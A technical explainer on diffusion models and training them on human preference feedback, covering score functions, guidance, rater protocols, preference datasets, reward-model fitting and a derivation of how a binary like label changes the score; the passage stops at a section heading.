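# Training diffusion models on human preference feedback, including binary labels

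## Diffusion models, score functions and guidance

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. It is the leading method for producing images from text, and it also generates video, audio and candidate drug molecules. Developers first train an image model on a very large collection of captioned images, which it learns to imitate. In a second stage, called preference training, people judge the model's outputs, either by liking or disliking one image or by choosing between two. Developers then use these judgements to change what the model produces. Preference training methods differ considerably, but they all use the same basic techniques as the first stage.

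### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts by spoiling images on purpose. Take a clean image x_0, which to the computer is a long list of numbers, and draw a second list ε of the same length from a standard normal distribution. Then mix the two:

x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The index t is the noise level. At t = 0 the image is intact (a_t = 1, σ_t = 0), and at the highest level it is almost entirely noise. Schedules for a_t and σ_t vary. The original models keep a_t² + σ_t² = 1, while flow matching, a later formulation, uses the straight line a_t = 1 − t, σ_t = t. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the time variable and rescaling turns any such schedule into any other. In many text-to-image models, x_0 is a compressed representation of the picture, not its pixels. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues,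 2024) credits this change with making these models practical to run.

The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt c, and has to say which noise went in. Its loss is the squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over images, noise levels and noise draws. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gave this training method its standard form, for models without a prompt. Each training step picks an image and, at random, one of 1,000 noise levels. It adds the noise all at once with the mixing formula, without simulating the levels in between, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

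This loss is a reweighted version of a bound on the log-likelihood, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data. Ho and colleagues trained one model on the bound itself and another on the simple loss, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The model trained on the bound had a slightly better likelihood bound (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, where lower is better), but its images were much worse. Its FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, was 13.51, against 3.17 for the model trained on the simple loss.

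To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise and asks the network for its noise prediction ε̂. Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε̂)/a_t. At high noise the estimate is a blur, roughly an average of all the images that might lie underneath, so the sampler does not jump to it. It moves to the next lower noise level and asks again:

x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε̂

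This is the update of DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Sampling commonly takes hundreds of steps (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Diffusion Models*), though faster samplers need far fewer. Coarse structure appears before detail.

### The score function

Write p_t(x_t | c) for the probability density of noised images at level t, given the prompt. The score function is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the noisy image:

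s(x_t, t, c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | c)

The score is a vector with one entry per pixel, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) built a general theory on an older mathematical result, which is that the noising process has an exact reverse that depends on the data only through the score. Getting a different distribution of images from the same sampler therefore requires changing the score, so much of preference training consists of working out what a human judgement implies for the score.

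A network that predicts noise also estimates the score. For a known clean image x_0, the noised image x_t follows a normal distribution centred on a_t x_0, and the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − a_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. The network isn't given x_0, so the prediction that minimises its squared error is the average of ε over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. Averaging the gradients in the same way gives exactly the score of the noised data. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) therefore describes noise prediction as score regression up to a scale that depends on the schedule.

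Some networks instead predict the clean image, and others predict a velocity, the rate at which x_t changes as t increases. The velocity is a_t′ x_0 + σ_t′ ε, where primes mark derivatives with respect to t. On the straight-line schedule, this equals ε − x_0. All of these predictions can be converted to the score by arithmetic.

| The network predicts | Target in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε̂ | ε | −ε̂ / σ_t |
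| Clean image, x̂_0 | x_0 | (a_t x̂_0 − x_t) / σ_t² |
| Velocity, v̂ (straight-line schedule) | ε − x_0 | −(x_t + (1 − t) v̂) / t |

Perfect predictions of the noise, the clean value and the velocity all convert to the same score, as in this example with a single pixel. Suppose its clean value is 0.5, the noise draw is −1 and t = 0.5 on the straight-line schedule, so the noisy value is −0.25. The noise prediction of −1 gives a score of 2, which pushes the pixel value up. The clean prediction of 0.5 gives (0.25 + 0.25)/0.25 = 2, and the velocity prediction of −1.5 gives −(−0.25 − 0.75)/0.5 = 2.

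Some papers, including *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025), define the velocity as a_t ε − σ_t x_0. The two definitions agree when a_t = cos t and σ_t = sin t but differ on the straight line, so copying a formula from one codebase to another can introduce an error that is hard to notice.

The losses for noise, clean-image and velocity prediction are also equivalent once each noise level has the right weight. The choice still matters in practice, because converting a network's prediction from one form to another can amplify its errors. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes noise prediction as weak at very low noise, clean-image prediction as unstable at high noise, and velocity prediction as more even across levels. A preference-training method derived for one kind of network carries over to the others, provided that the weights on the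 noise levels are converted too.

### Why the likelihood of an image is expensive

A language model yields the probability of a sentence cheaply, as the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Many preference methods began with language models and take that number for granted. A diffusion model has no equivalent. The same finished image could have come from a vast number of different noisy paths, and its density is an integral over all of them:

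p_θ(x_0) = ∫ p_θ(x_0, x_1, …, x_T) dx_1 … dx_T

Nobody can compute this integral directly. Ho and colleagues instead used a bound with a term for every noise level. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) reports that evaluating this bound takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network for one image.

There is an exact route. Song and colleagues showed that a deterministic process, the probability flow, has the same distribution of images at every noise level as the random one. Let v be its velocity field. Starting from a given image, one follows the flow up to pure noise, where the density is known, and keeps count along the way of how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image:

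log p(x_0) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

The divergence ∇·v is the local rate of stretching. An accurate answer typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, which is acceptable for measuring a few images but far too slow inside a training loop. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out that every optimisation step would need its own run of the equation solver. Lai and colleagues add that gradients passed back through a whole sampling trajectory can vanish or explode.

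Researchers are still looking for faster ways to compute the likelihoods of diffusion models. *Joint Distillation* trains a model to both sample and compute likelihoods quickly, and *StAD* (2026) learns the divergence in advance. Most preference methods for diffusion models instead replace the log-likelihood with a quantity that takes less compute, often the denoising error at one randomly drawn noise level.

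### Guidance

Guidance changes the score during sampling and leaves the network's weights alone. It rests on Bayes' rule, which splits the score for a prompt into two parts:

∇ log p_t(x_t | c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(c | x_t)

The first part pulls towards images in general, the second towards images that fit c. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, took the second part from a separate classifier p_ψ and put a multiplier on it. This is classifier guidance:

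s_w(x_t, t, c) = s(x_t, t) + w ∇ log p_ψ(c | x_t, t)

With a guidance weight w of 0 the condition has no effect, and w = 1 gives the ordinary conditional score. Values above 1 exaggerate the condition's effect, so the images match it more closely but vary less. The classifier has to work on images at every noise level, including levels where a person would see only static, so an ordinary image classifier will generally not work.

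Ho and Salimans (2022) raise a further objection to classifier guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Following a classifier's gradient is also a way to create adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. Because the usual quality metrics rely on image classifiers too, guidance might improve the scores without improving the pictures. This concern applies at least as much when the classifier predicts human approval.

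Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs only the diffusion model. During training a blank token ∅ replaces the prompt in a random share of the examples, typically a tenth, so that one network learns both the conditional and the unconditional score. The sampler then extrapolates from one to the other:

s_w(x_t, t, c) = s(x_t, t, ∅) + w [s(x_t, t, c) − s(x_t, t, ∅)]

The same formula works for noise, clean-image or velocity predictions, because the conversions between them are linear and the two coefficients, w and 1 − w, sum to one. Conventions for the guidance weight also differ. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their weight of 3 corresponds to a weight of 4 in the formula above.

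In practice, classifier-free guidance gives clearly better images than classifier guidance. A plausible reason, given in *Generative Models* (2026), is that a classifier can label a picture correctly while ignoring most of it, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole picture. However, Ho and Salimans stress that the bracketed difference is not guaranteed to be the gradient of any real classifier, so Bayes' rule motivates the method but does not fully justify it.

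Lai and colleagues show that, in general, neither version of guidance with weight w produces clean images with density proportional to p(x_0) p(c | x_0)^w, even with perfect scores and a perfect solver. This is because averaging probabilities and then raising the result to a power gives a different answer from raising them to the power first. Suppose a noisy image could equally well have come from two clean ones, which fit the condition with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The noisy image then fits with probability 0.5. With w = 2, the guided score uses the square of that average, 0.25, but the target distribution requires the average of the squares, 0.41. The discrepancy disappears at w = 1. Large guidance weights are therefore a useful heuristic, not an exact reweighting.

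### From imitation to preference

The denoising loss does not measure human preference. It trains a model to match its training images, and a perfect match to the web would include the web's bad crops, dull snapshots and careless captions in their usual proportions. A better fit may not even be noticeable, since Ho and colleagues found that most of the information their models needed to encode an image exactly described imperceptible details. Liu and colleagues describe the typical result as technically plausible images that miss an artistic nuance or part of a complicated prompt. Stronger guidance towards the prompt helps with only some of these problems, because an image can be what Lai and colleagues call "on-condition but off-preference", meaning that it contains everything in the prompt but few people would choose it.

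The usual way to state the goal is to ask for high reward without straying far from the model one already has. Let p_ref be the reference model, the diffusion model before preference training, and let the reward be r(x_0, c), the probability that a person likes image x_0 for prompt c. (In practice a network trained on judgements has to estimate it, and other scores can take its place.) The new model p should maximise, for each prompt,

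E[r(x_0, c)] − τ KL(p ‖ p_ref)

with the average taken over the new model's own images. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log(p/p_ref) under p, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part, and τ sets its price. Most papers write β for τ.

This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x_0 | c) = p_ref(x_0 | c) exp(r(x_0, c)/τ) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes τ log Z(c) − τ KL(p ‖ p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest, at zero, when p equals p*.

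The optimum is the reference model with its outputs reweighted. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, one with a like probability of 0.8 and the other of 0.3. The optimal model produces the first about 1.6 times as often as the second at τ = 1, and about 148 times as often at τ = 0.1. A small τ concentrates the model on a narrow set of high-scoring images, and Lai and colleagues warn that it also risks instability and reward hacking, where the score rises without people liking the images more. A large τ keeps the model close to the reference. An image with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at any τ, because reweighting only multiplies the reference probabilities.

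The optimum is hard to sample from directly, because Z(c) is a sum over all possible images and the reweighting applies to clean images, while the sampler needs a score at every noise level. Practitioners approximate it in three ways. Conditioning treats the judgement as one more condition, like the prompt, and steers sampling towards images with the label "liked". Direct fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights with a supervised loss on images that people have already judged; the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used text-to-image model, did this with pairs of images. Reinforcement learning has the model generate new images, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely.

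## Collecting judgements and training a model to predict them

Conditioning, direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all start with people answering a question about images, and that question determines what the labels mean. Because raters can't judge images as fast as a training run generates them, many methods then train a reward model, a network that scores new images by predicting how people would judge them.

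### What to ask the rater

| Question | Effort per answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this image good? | One image, one click | How good it is, how hard the prompt was, how strict the rater is |
| Which of these two is better? | Two images, one click | Whether either image is any good |
| Put these images in order | Many comparisons at once | The size of the gaps, and whether the top image is any good |
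| Score this image from 1 to 7 | One image, a finer decision | A shared meaning for each point on the scale |
| Where is the fault? | Close inspection and several clicks | Whether people would like the image anyway |

Raters are most commonly asked to compare pairs of images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested three formats: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Allowing ties avoids forced choices between equally good images, which mostly add noise.

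Rankings yield more comparisons per prompt. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators first scored every image on seven-point scales and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, which they found in about 21% of images. They then sorted four to nine images into five slots, with at most two images per slot. Nine images can yield 32 untied pairs, but far fewer independent judgements, because ranking A above B and B above C implies A above C. The written instructions also specified how to resolve conflicts between criteria, such as ranking a less toxic image above one that matched the prompt better, so a reward model trained on these rankings learns those rules as well as the raters' own preferences.

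Raters can mark an image to show what went wrong. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), they clicked on each flaw or mismatch with the prompt, and each click covered a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image height. They also marked the words that the image had failed to depict and gave four scores on five-point scales. This takes a lot of work per image, and the resulting dataset is small, with about 18,000 images and 27 annotators according to *ImageDoctor* (2025). Comparing images on separate criteria takes less work and can also show why one lost. The annotators for *HPSv3++* (2026) compared pairs once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality.

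### A binary protocol

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, asked labellers the simplest question, whether an image matched its prompt. They combined 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city". Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated up to 60 images per prompt, 27,528 in all. Two labellers saw three images for the same prompt at a time. They marked each one "good" if it matched and "bad" if it didn't, and skipped the hard cases, which the researchers left out of training.

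| Prompt type | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |
| All, as reported | 27,528 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 5.0% |

(The reported total does not quite match the rows above it. Weighted by the number of images, they average 42.6% good.)

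An image is labelled "good" here if it matches its prompt, so even an ugly picture counts as good if the prompt asked for two green dogs in a city and the picture shows them. The like probability r estimated from these labels is therefore the probability that a labeller finds the prompt satisfied. Lee and colleagues chose binary labels because it is fairly clear whether an image matches such a simple prompt, and they recommended rankings for artistic or open-ended prompts.

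Rater agreement supports that choice. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), three people judged whether each of a set of statements was true of an image. All three agreed on 84.9% of the statements, which means that any two of them agreed on about 90%. For statements with a negation, all three agreed on 70.2%. By comparison, two of Xu and colleagues' trained annotators agreed on only 65.3% of their overall preferences between images.

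### The zero-point problem

The good rates in the table differ by a factor of two between counts and colours. The colour images are not twice as good in any general sense. Stable Diffusion v1.5 simply draws a red dog more reliably than it draws exactly four dogs. A simplified model of a binary label separates the influences:

log[r / (1 − r)] = q(x_0, c) − d(c) − h

The left side is the log-odds of a like, q is the quality of the image for its prompt, d is the difficulty of the prompt, and h is the strictness of the rater. A label depends only on the total, so a "bad" label alone doesn't show whether the image was poor, the prompt was hard or the rater was strict. Binary labels therefore have no common zero from which to measure quality, which is the zero-point problem.

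In a collection with equal numbers of count and colour images, two-thirds of the good labels would belong to colour prompts, so training on the good images would mostly reinforce what the model already does well. A reward model could also look accurate without using the images. Excluding skipped images, always predicting "bad" for counts and "good" for colours would be right 64% of the time for counts and 77% for colours.

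Difficulty also changes how much an improvement counts. Two images that differ by 1 in log-odds might have probabilities of being liked of 0.38 and 0.62 on a prompt of middling difficulty, but 0.95 and 0.98 on an easy one. When training maximises r, the same improvement therefore counts eight times as much on the middling prompt.

A pair largely avoids the problem. Suppose one rater labels images A and B for the same prompt, independently, and likes exactly one of them. The odds that the liked image is A are

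r_A (1 − r_B) : r_B (1 − r_A)

and the logarithm of this ratio is q_A − q_B. The difficulty of the prompt and the strictness of the rater both cancel. Developers can get the same benefit from binary labels if they collect several per prompt. *DPOK* (2023) did this by matching good images with bad ones for the same prompt, which gave 1,154 pairs from 41 counting prompts. A prompt whose images are all good or all bad contributes nothing.

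Asking raters to compare images cancels out differences in how strict they are, but not differences in taste. A rater who cares most about how well an image matches the prompt may choose a different winner from one who cares most about the lighting. Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit a separate preference model for each of the dataset's 631 most active users.

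Unlike binary labels, pairs also don't record whether the winner is acceptable. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, show winning images from Pick-a-Pic with obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. A model trained to imitate the winners would learn these flaws too.

### The main datasets of pairs

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
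| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 | Users of a web app | The same users |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts | Trained annotators from a data company |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | Earlier datasets, captions of photographs, Midjourney users | 9 to 19 tested annotators per pair, or the Midjourney user |

Pick-a-Pic's raters judged images for prompts they had written themselves. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. The developers required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who judged implausibly fast. They first reported 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users; *FestDPO* (2026) gives the size of the larger second version. Users knew what they had wanted, while outsiders could only guess, but each label records one person's choice.

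Professional annotators spent two months on ImageReward's 8,878 prompts. They first had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers, and inspectors checked every annotation. But the researchers agreed with one another on only 71.2% of pairs. Much of that disagreement probably reflects taste, which training annotators further would not remove.

HPDv3, the dataset behind *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), adds newer models and real photographs to the older HPDv2. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Average rater agreement, which the developers call "convergence", was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2. Some of this increase may come from easier pairs, since raters are likely to agree when a good photograph is paired with an old model's output. The labels for the 331,955 Midjourney images are the users'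 own choices and did not go through the multi-rater check.

Commercial collections are even larger. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of competing models without knowing which model made which. The votes cover more than 100 models.

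### Turning pairs into binary labels

Some training methods need a label for each image, while most public data consists of pairs. The usual conversion labels the preferred image in each pair as liked and the other as disliked. Diffusion-KTO, which trains on such labels, converts the Pick-a-Pic dataset this way.

This conversion discards the information about which image each one was compared with. Suppose an image has a quality of 2 on the log-odds scale. It wins 88% of the time against an image of quality 0, but only 27% of the time against an image of quality 3, so its binary label depends as much on the other image as on its own quality. Because Pick-a-Pic keeps the winner on screen, an image can win twice and then lose, receiving two likes and a dislike from the same user within a minute. Some excellent images are therefore labelled as dislikes and some poor ones as likes, and every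 prompt has the same proportion of likes, however hard it is. The conversion also has no suitable label for ties.

The converted labels contain a signal because better images win more often. But r is now the chance that an image beats whichever image it was paired with, which differs from the chance that a person would like the image if they saw it alone.

### How much nine labels reveal

An image's like probability is the share of a population of raters who would like it, and a few labels give only a rough estimate. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one for small samples.

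| Likes | Estimate of r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 60 of 90 | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.76 |

If six out of nine people like an image, it is still unclear whether most people would. Even if all nine like it, three in ten people overall could still dislike it.

The same arithmetic applies to choices between two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Wilson Lee, 2026) gives the number of choices needed as roughly 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. This number gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A win rate of 56% therefore takes about 730 choices to detect. In Pick-a-Pic, 14.2% of the comparisons had a δ of 0.10 or less, and a difference that small takes at least 260 choices to detect.

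Nobody collects 90 labels for each of a million images, but a reward model can learn from one or two per image because it combines labels from similar images. If raters dislike many pictures of hands with six fingers, the model should give a new one a low score even though nobody has rated it. For training, a fixed labelling budget is therefore usually better spent on many images than on repeated labels for a few. Repeated labels are worth paying for in the test set, where they make it possible to measure how much of the error comes from disagreement between raters.

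### Fitting a reward model

For binary labels, let y be 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, and let r_φ(x_0, c) be the network's prediction, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Two losses are common, squared error and cross-entropy:

L_SE = E (y − r_φ)²

L_CE = −E [y log r_φ + (1 − y) log(1 − r_φ)]

Expected squared error and expected cross-entropy are both lowest when the network predicts the true probability that an image is liked. If that probability is r and the network predicts p, the expected squared error is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². Its derivative, 2(p − r), is zero at p = r. The derivative for cross-entropy, (p − r)/[p(1 − p)], is zero at the same point but can be much larger when p is near 0 or 1. When the network gives a liked image a probability of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the cross-entropy is 4.6 and has no maximum. Cross-entropy therefore corrects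 confident mistakes faster, but it also makes wrong labels more harmful.

Lee and colleagues used squared error. Their reward function takes the output of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and passes it through a small network with two hidden layers. They added a second task, prompt classification. For each image labelled good, a program wrote altered prompts, for example by changing "red dog" to "green dog". The reward function then had to identify the original prompt c_1 among the N candidates:

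P(c_1 | x_0) = exp(r_φ(x_0, c_1)/T) / Σ_j exp(r_φ(x_0, c_j)/T)

The extra loss is −log P(c_1 | x_0), with T = 2 and a weight of 0.5. This task varies the prompt for a fixed image, unlike a preference pair, which compares images for the same prompt. A reward function that scores only how attractive an image is can't lower this loss, because it gives the image the same score for every prompt.

The extra loss improved accuracy on both familiar and new prompts, but it also pushes r_φ above the true like probability. Because r_φ cannot exceed 1, scoring the original prompt 1 and all nine altered prompts 0 still gives only P = 0.15, so the loss always pushes the original's score up. This matters for any method that uses r_φ as a probability and not just for ranking.

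Correcting for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes causes a similar distortion. Lee and colleagues describe their labels as class-balanced, and developers with less balanced data often give the rarer label extra weight. If likes count k times as much as dislikes, the network learns odds that are k times too high. With k = 4, an image with a true like probability of 0.2 gets a prediction of 0.5. Dividing the predicted odds by k corrects the error. Reweighting each prompt separately, so that likes and dislikes balance within it, also removes some of the zero-point problem, but it discards how often that prompt's images are actually liked.

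Pairs call for a different loss. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each image a score f_φ and sets

P(A preferred to B | c) = σ(f_φ(A, c) − f_φ(B, c))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(f_φ(winner, c) − f_φ(loser, c)), averaged over the pairs. This is the formula that came out of the two independent binary labels above, with the log-odds of a like as the score. But adding any number to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and σ(f_φ) is not a like probability unless someone calibrates it on binary labels.

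Two refinements deal with unclear choices. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, their CLIP-based scorer, they set the target for a tie to one half for each image. They also gave each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared, so that a few popular prompts would not dominate. In HPSv3, Ma and colleagues predict a mean and a spread for each score and average the Bradley-Terry formula over the resulting distributions, so the network can represent uncertainty. This raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%. Replacing CLIP, which reached 63.5% on the same data, with a much larger vision-language model made a bigger difference.

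### Accuracy on held-out choices

The standard test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the image people chose. The percentages below come from Ma and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from *HPSv3++*.

| Scorer | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
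| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | 66.0 | 70.5 | 86.7 |

Random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, where some cases involving ties earn half a point. Human experts scored 68.0%, lower than PickScore. These experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues and had not written the prompts, so the result mainly shows how hard it is to guess what a stranger had in mind.

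Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If two annotators agree on 65.3% of pairs, the best possible predictor of one annotator's choices is right between 65% of the time, if some pairs are obvious and raters split evenly on the rest, and 78%, if all pairs are equally contentious. The ImageReward test set uses annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most, so its limit is probably higher. Still, scores of about 66% may be closer to the limit than they look.

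Models have more room to improve on HPDv3, and their accuracy there has risen faster. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which builds its reward model on a diffusion network, reaches 77.6%. HPSv3++ gained about ten points from a training stage that added unlabelled images from several generators, but it does no better than HPSv3 on the two older test sets. On its own test data, it predicts judgements of prompt-following (88.1%) more accurately than judgements of aesthetics (79.1%).

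Average accuracy also hides the kinds of prompt a reward model handles badly. *DPOK* found that ImageReward agreed with people on 86% of pairs for colour prompts, 74% for counts and 65% for complex prompts from real users. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested reward models directly against binary labels. They collected three labels for each of 27,500 images and measured how often a good image outscored a bad one for the same prompt, where chance is 50%. On counting prompts, the rate was 60% for CLIP, 66% for ImageReward and 73% for PickScore. It rose to 81% when they combined two reward models and compared each score with the scores for altered prompts, much as in Lee and colleagues' extra task.

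Lee and colleagues' reward function was about 80% accurate on prompts with new objects. That is a good result for a small network, but the task is much easier than predicting overall preference. Halving the number of images per prompt lowered accuracy on both old and new prompts.

Ban and colleagues found that their Arena model, even with 5 million votes, largely missed details that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present. They supplemented it with checklists of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, which a vision-language model answers for each image. Without such additions, training against the reward model eventually made the images worse while their scores kept rising.

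### Filtering preference data

The simplest filters remove careless raters and low-quality prompts before training, as Ban and colleagues did. Test sets also need checking. *RubricRM* (2026) reports wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench, a widely used benchmark. The paper also leaves out ties and pairs in which both images were bad, although "both bad" is an absolute judgement, which an ordinary pair lacks.

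A second approach keeps only the pairs on which people clearly agree. Among pairs with several raters, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those with a confidence level above 95%. This removes many errors, but it also removes the evidence that some choices are close. If the training data contain no 60–40 splits, a Bradley-Terry model's probabilities will tend to be too extreme, even when its rankings are right.

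Automated judges can do the filtering more cheaply. HPSv3++ discarded a pair when both a vision-language model and the older HPSv3 disagreed with the human label. This cut the prompt-following data from 145,000 pairs to 95,000 and the aesthetic data from 164,000 to 117,000. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been sound judgements that the existing models could not predict. Applying the same filter to the test set would also inflate the scores of new models that resemble the judges.

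Pairs can also be selected by the age of their images. *Linear-DPO* (2026) kept only the 210,008 of HPDv3's 1.17 million pairs that had images from newer generators or real photographs, on the grounds that older and worse images can hold back a strong model.

The most drastic reduction comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They noticed that in most Pick-a-Pic pairs the two images get nearly the same PickScore, so that another rater could easily have chosen differently. They gave each pair a value

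|f(winner, c) − f(loser, c)| + α · (prompt quality) + γ · log(distance to similar prompts)

and kept the highest. A language model rates the quality of the prompt, and the last term favours unusual prompts. With less than 0.5% of the data, they fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion that human judges preferred to one trained on the full set, by a margin of 17%, using under 1% of the computing time.

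The filter includes the two extra terms because selecting on the score gap alone lowered the average prompt quality from 6.8 to 5.7 out of 10 and made the wording less varied. The gap is also an absolute value, so the filter keeps pairs in which PickScore gives a much higher score to the image the human rejected. These pairs might be the most instructive examples in the dataset or just misclicks, and one label per pair isn't enough to tell which.

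## How a preference label changes the score function

A reward model rates finished images, but a diffusion sampler works on noisy ones and needs the score function at every noise level. Bayes' rule connects the two by giving an exact formula for the score of the distribution of images people like. Comparing the usual approximations with this formula shows where they are wrong and by how much.

### The liked and disliked distributions

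Suppose the base model generates an image x_0 for the prompt c, and a rater likes it with probability r(x_0, c). If someone keeps only the liked images, Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

p⁺(x_0 | c) = p(x_0 | c) r(x_0, c) / r̄(c)

Here p is the base model's distribution and r̄(c) is the share of its images for this prompt that get a like. The disliked images follow the same pattern:

p⁻(x_0 | c) = p(x_0 | c) [1 − r(x_0, c)] / [1 − r̄(c)]

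Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, start from these two distributions. Like the KL-penalised optimum, both are reweighted versions of the base model.

The average like probability under p⁺ is r̄ + Var(r)/r̄, where Var(r) is the variance of r across the base model's images for the prompt. This average is never lower than r̄. The gain depends on how much r varies between images, so there is no gain if all the images for a prompt have the same like probability, whether high or low.

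For example, let an "image" be a single number, either +1 or −1, which the base model produces equally often. People like +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so the base model's average like probability, r̄, is 0.5. The value +1 makes up 80% of the liked distribution and 20% of the disliked one, so their average like probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32.

### The score at each noise level

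To sample from the liked distribution, one needs the score of its noised version. Noise is added to a liked image in the same way as to any other, so the density of noised liked images is

p⁺_t(x_t | c) = ∫ q(x_t | x_0) p(x_0 | c) r(x_0, c) dx_0 / r̄(c)

where q(x_t | x_0) is the normal distribution that the mixing formula defines. By Bayes' rule, q(x_t | x_0) p(x_0 | c) equals p_t(x_t | c) p(x_0 | x_t, c). The first factor does not depend on x_0 and comes out of the integral. What remains inside is an average of r:

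p⁺_t(x_t | c) = p_t(x_t | c) r_t(x_t, c) / r̄(c)

r_t(x_t, c) = E[r(x_0, c) | x_t, c]

The function r_t is the average like probability over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes r̄(c), which does not depend on x_t:

s⁺(x_t, t, c) = s(x_t, t, c) + ∇ log r_t(x_t, c)

The liked score is therefore the base score plus one extra term. This is classifier guidance with a weight of 1, where the classifier predicts whether a person will like the finished image. The derivation assumes the rater judged the clean image, so the noise does not affect the label.

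With no noise, r_t is r. In pure noise, the noisy image contains no information about the clean one, so r_t equals r̄(c) everywhere and the extra term vanishes. A label therefore has little effect at the very start of sampling and more once the noisy image makes some clean images more likely than others.

In the example, let x_t = 0.6 x_0 + 0.8 ε and take the noisy value x_t = 0. The two clean images are equally likely to have produced this value, so their contributions cancel and the base score is 0. The average like probability r_t is 0.5. It rises at a rate of 0.28125 as x_t increases, because larger noisy values are more likely to have come from +1. The extra term is 0.28125/0.5 = 0.5625, which is also the liked score because the base score is 0. The same calculation for the disliked distribution gives −0.5625.

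### Why a classifier trained on clean images is not enough

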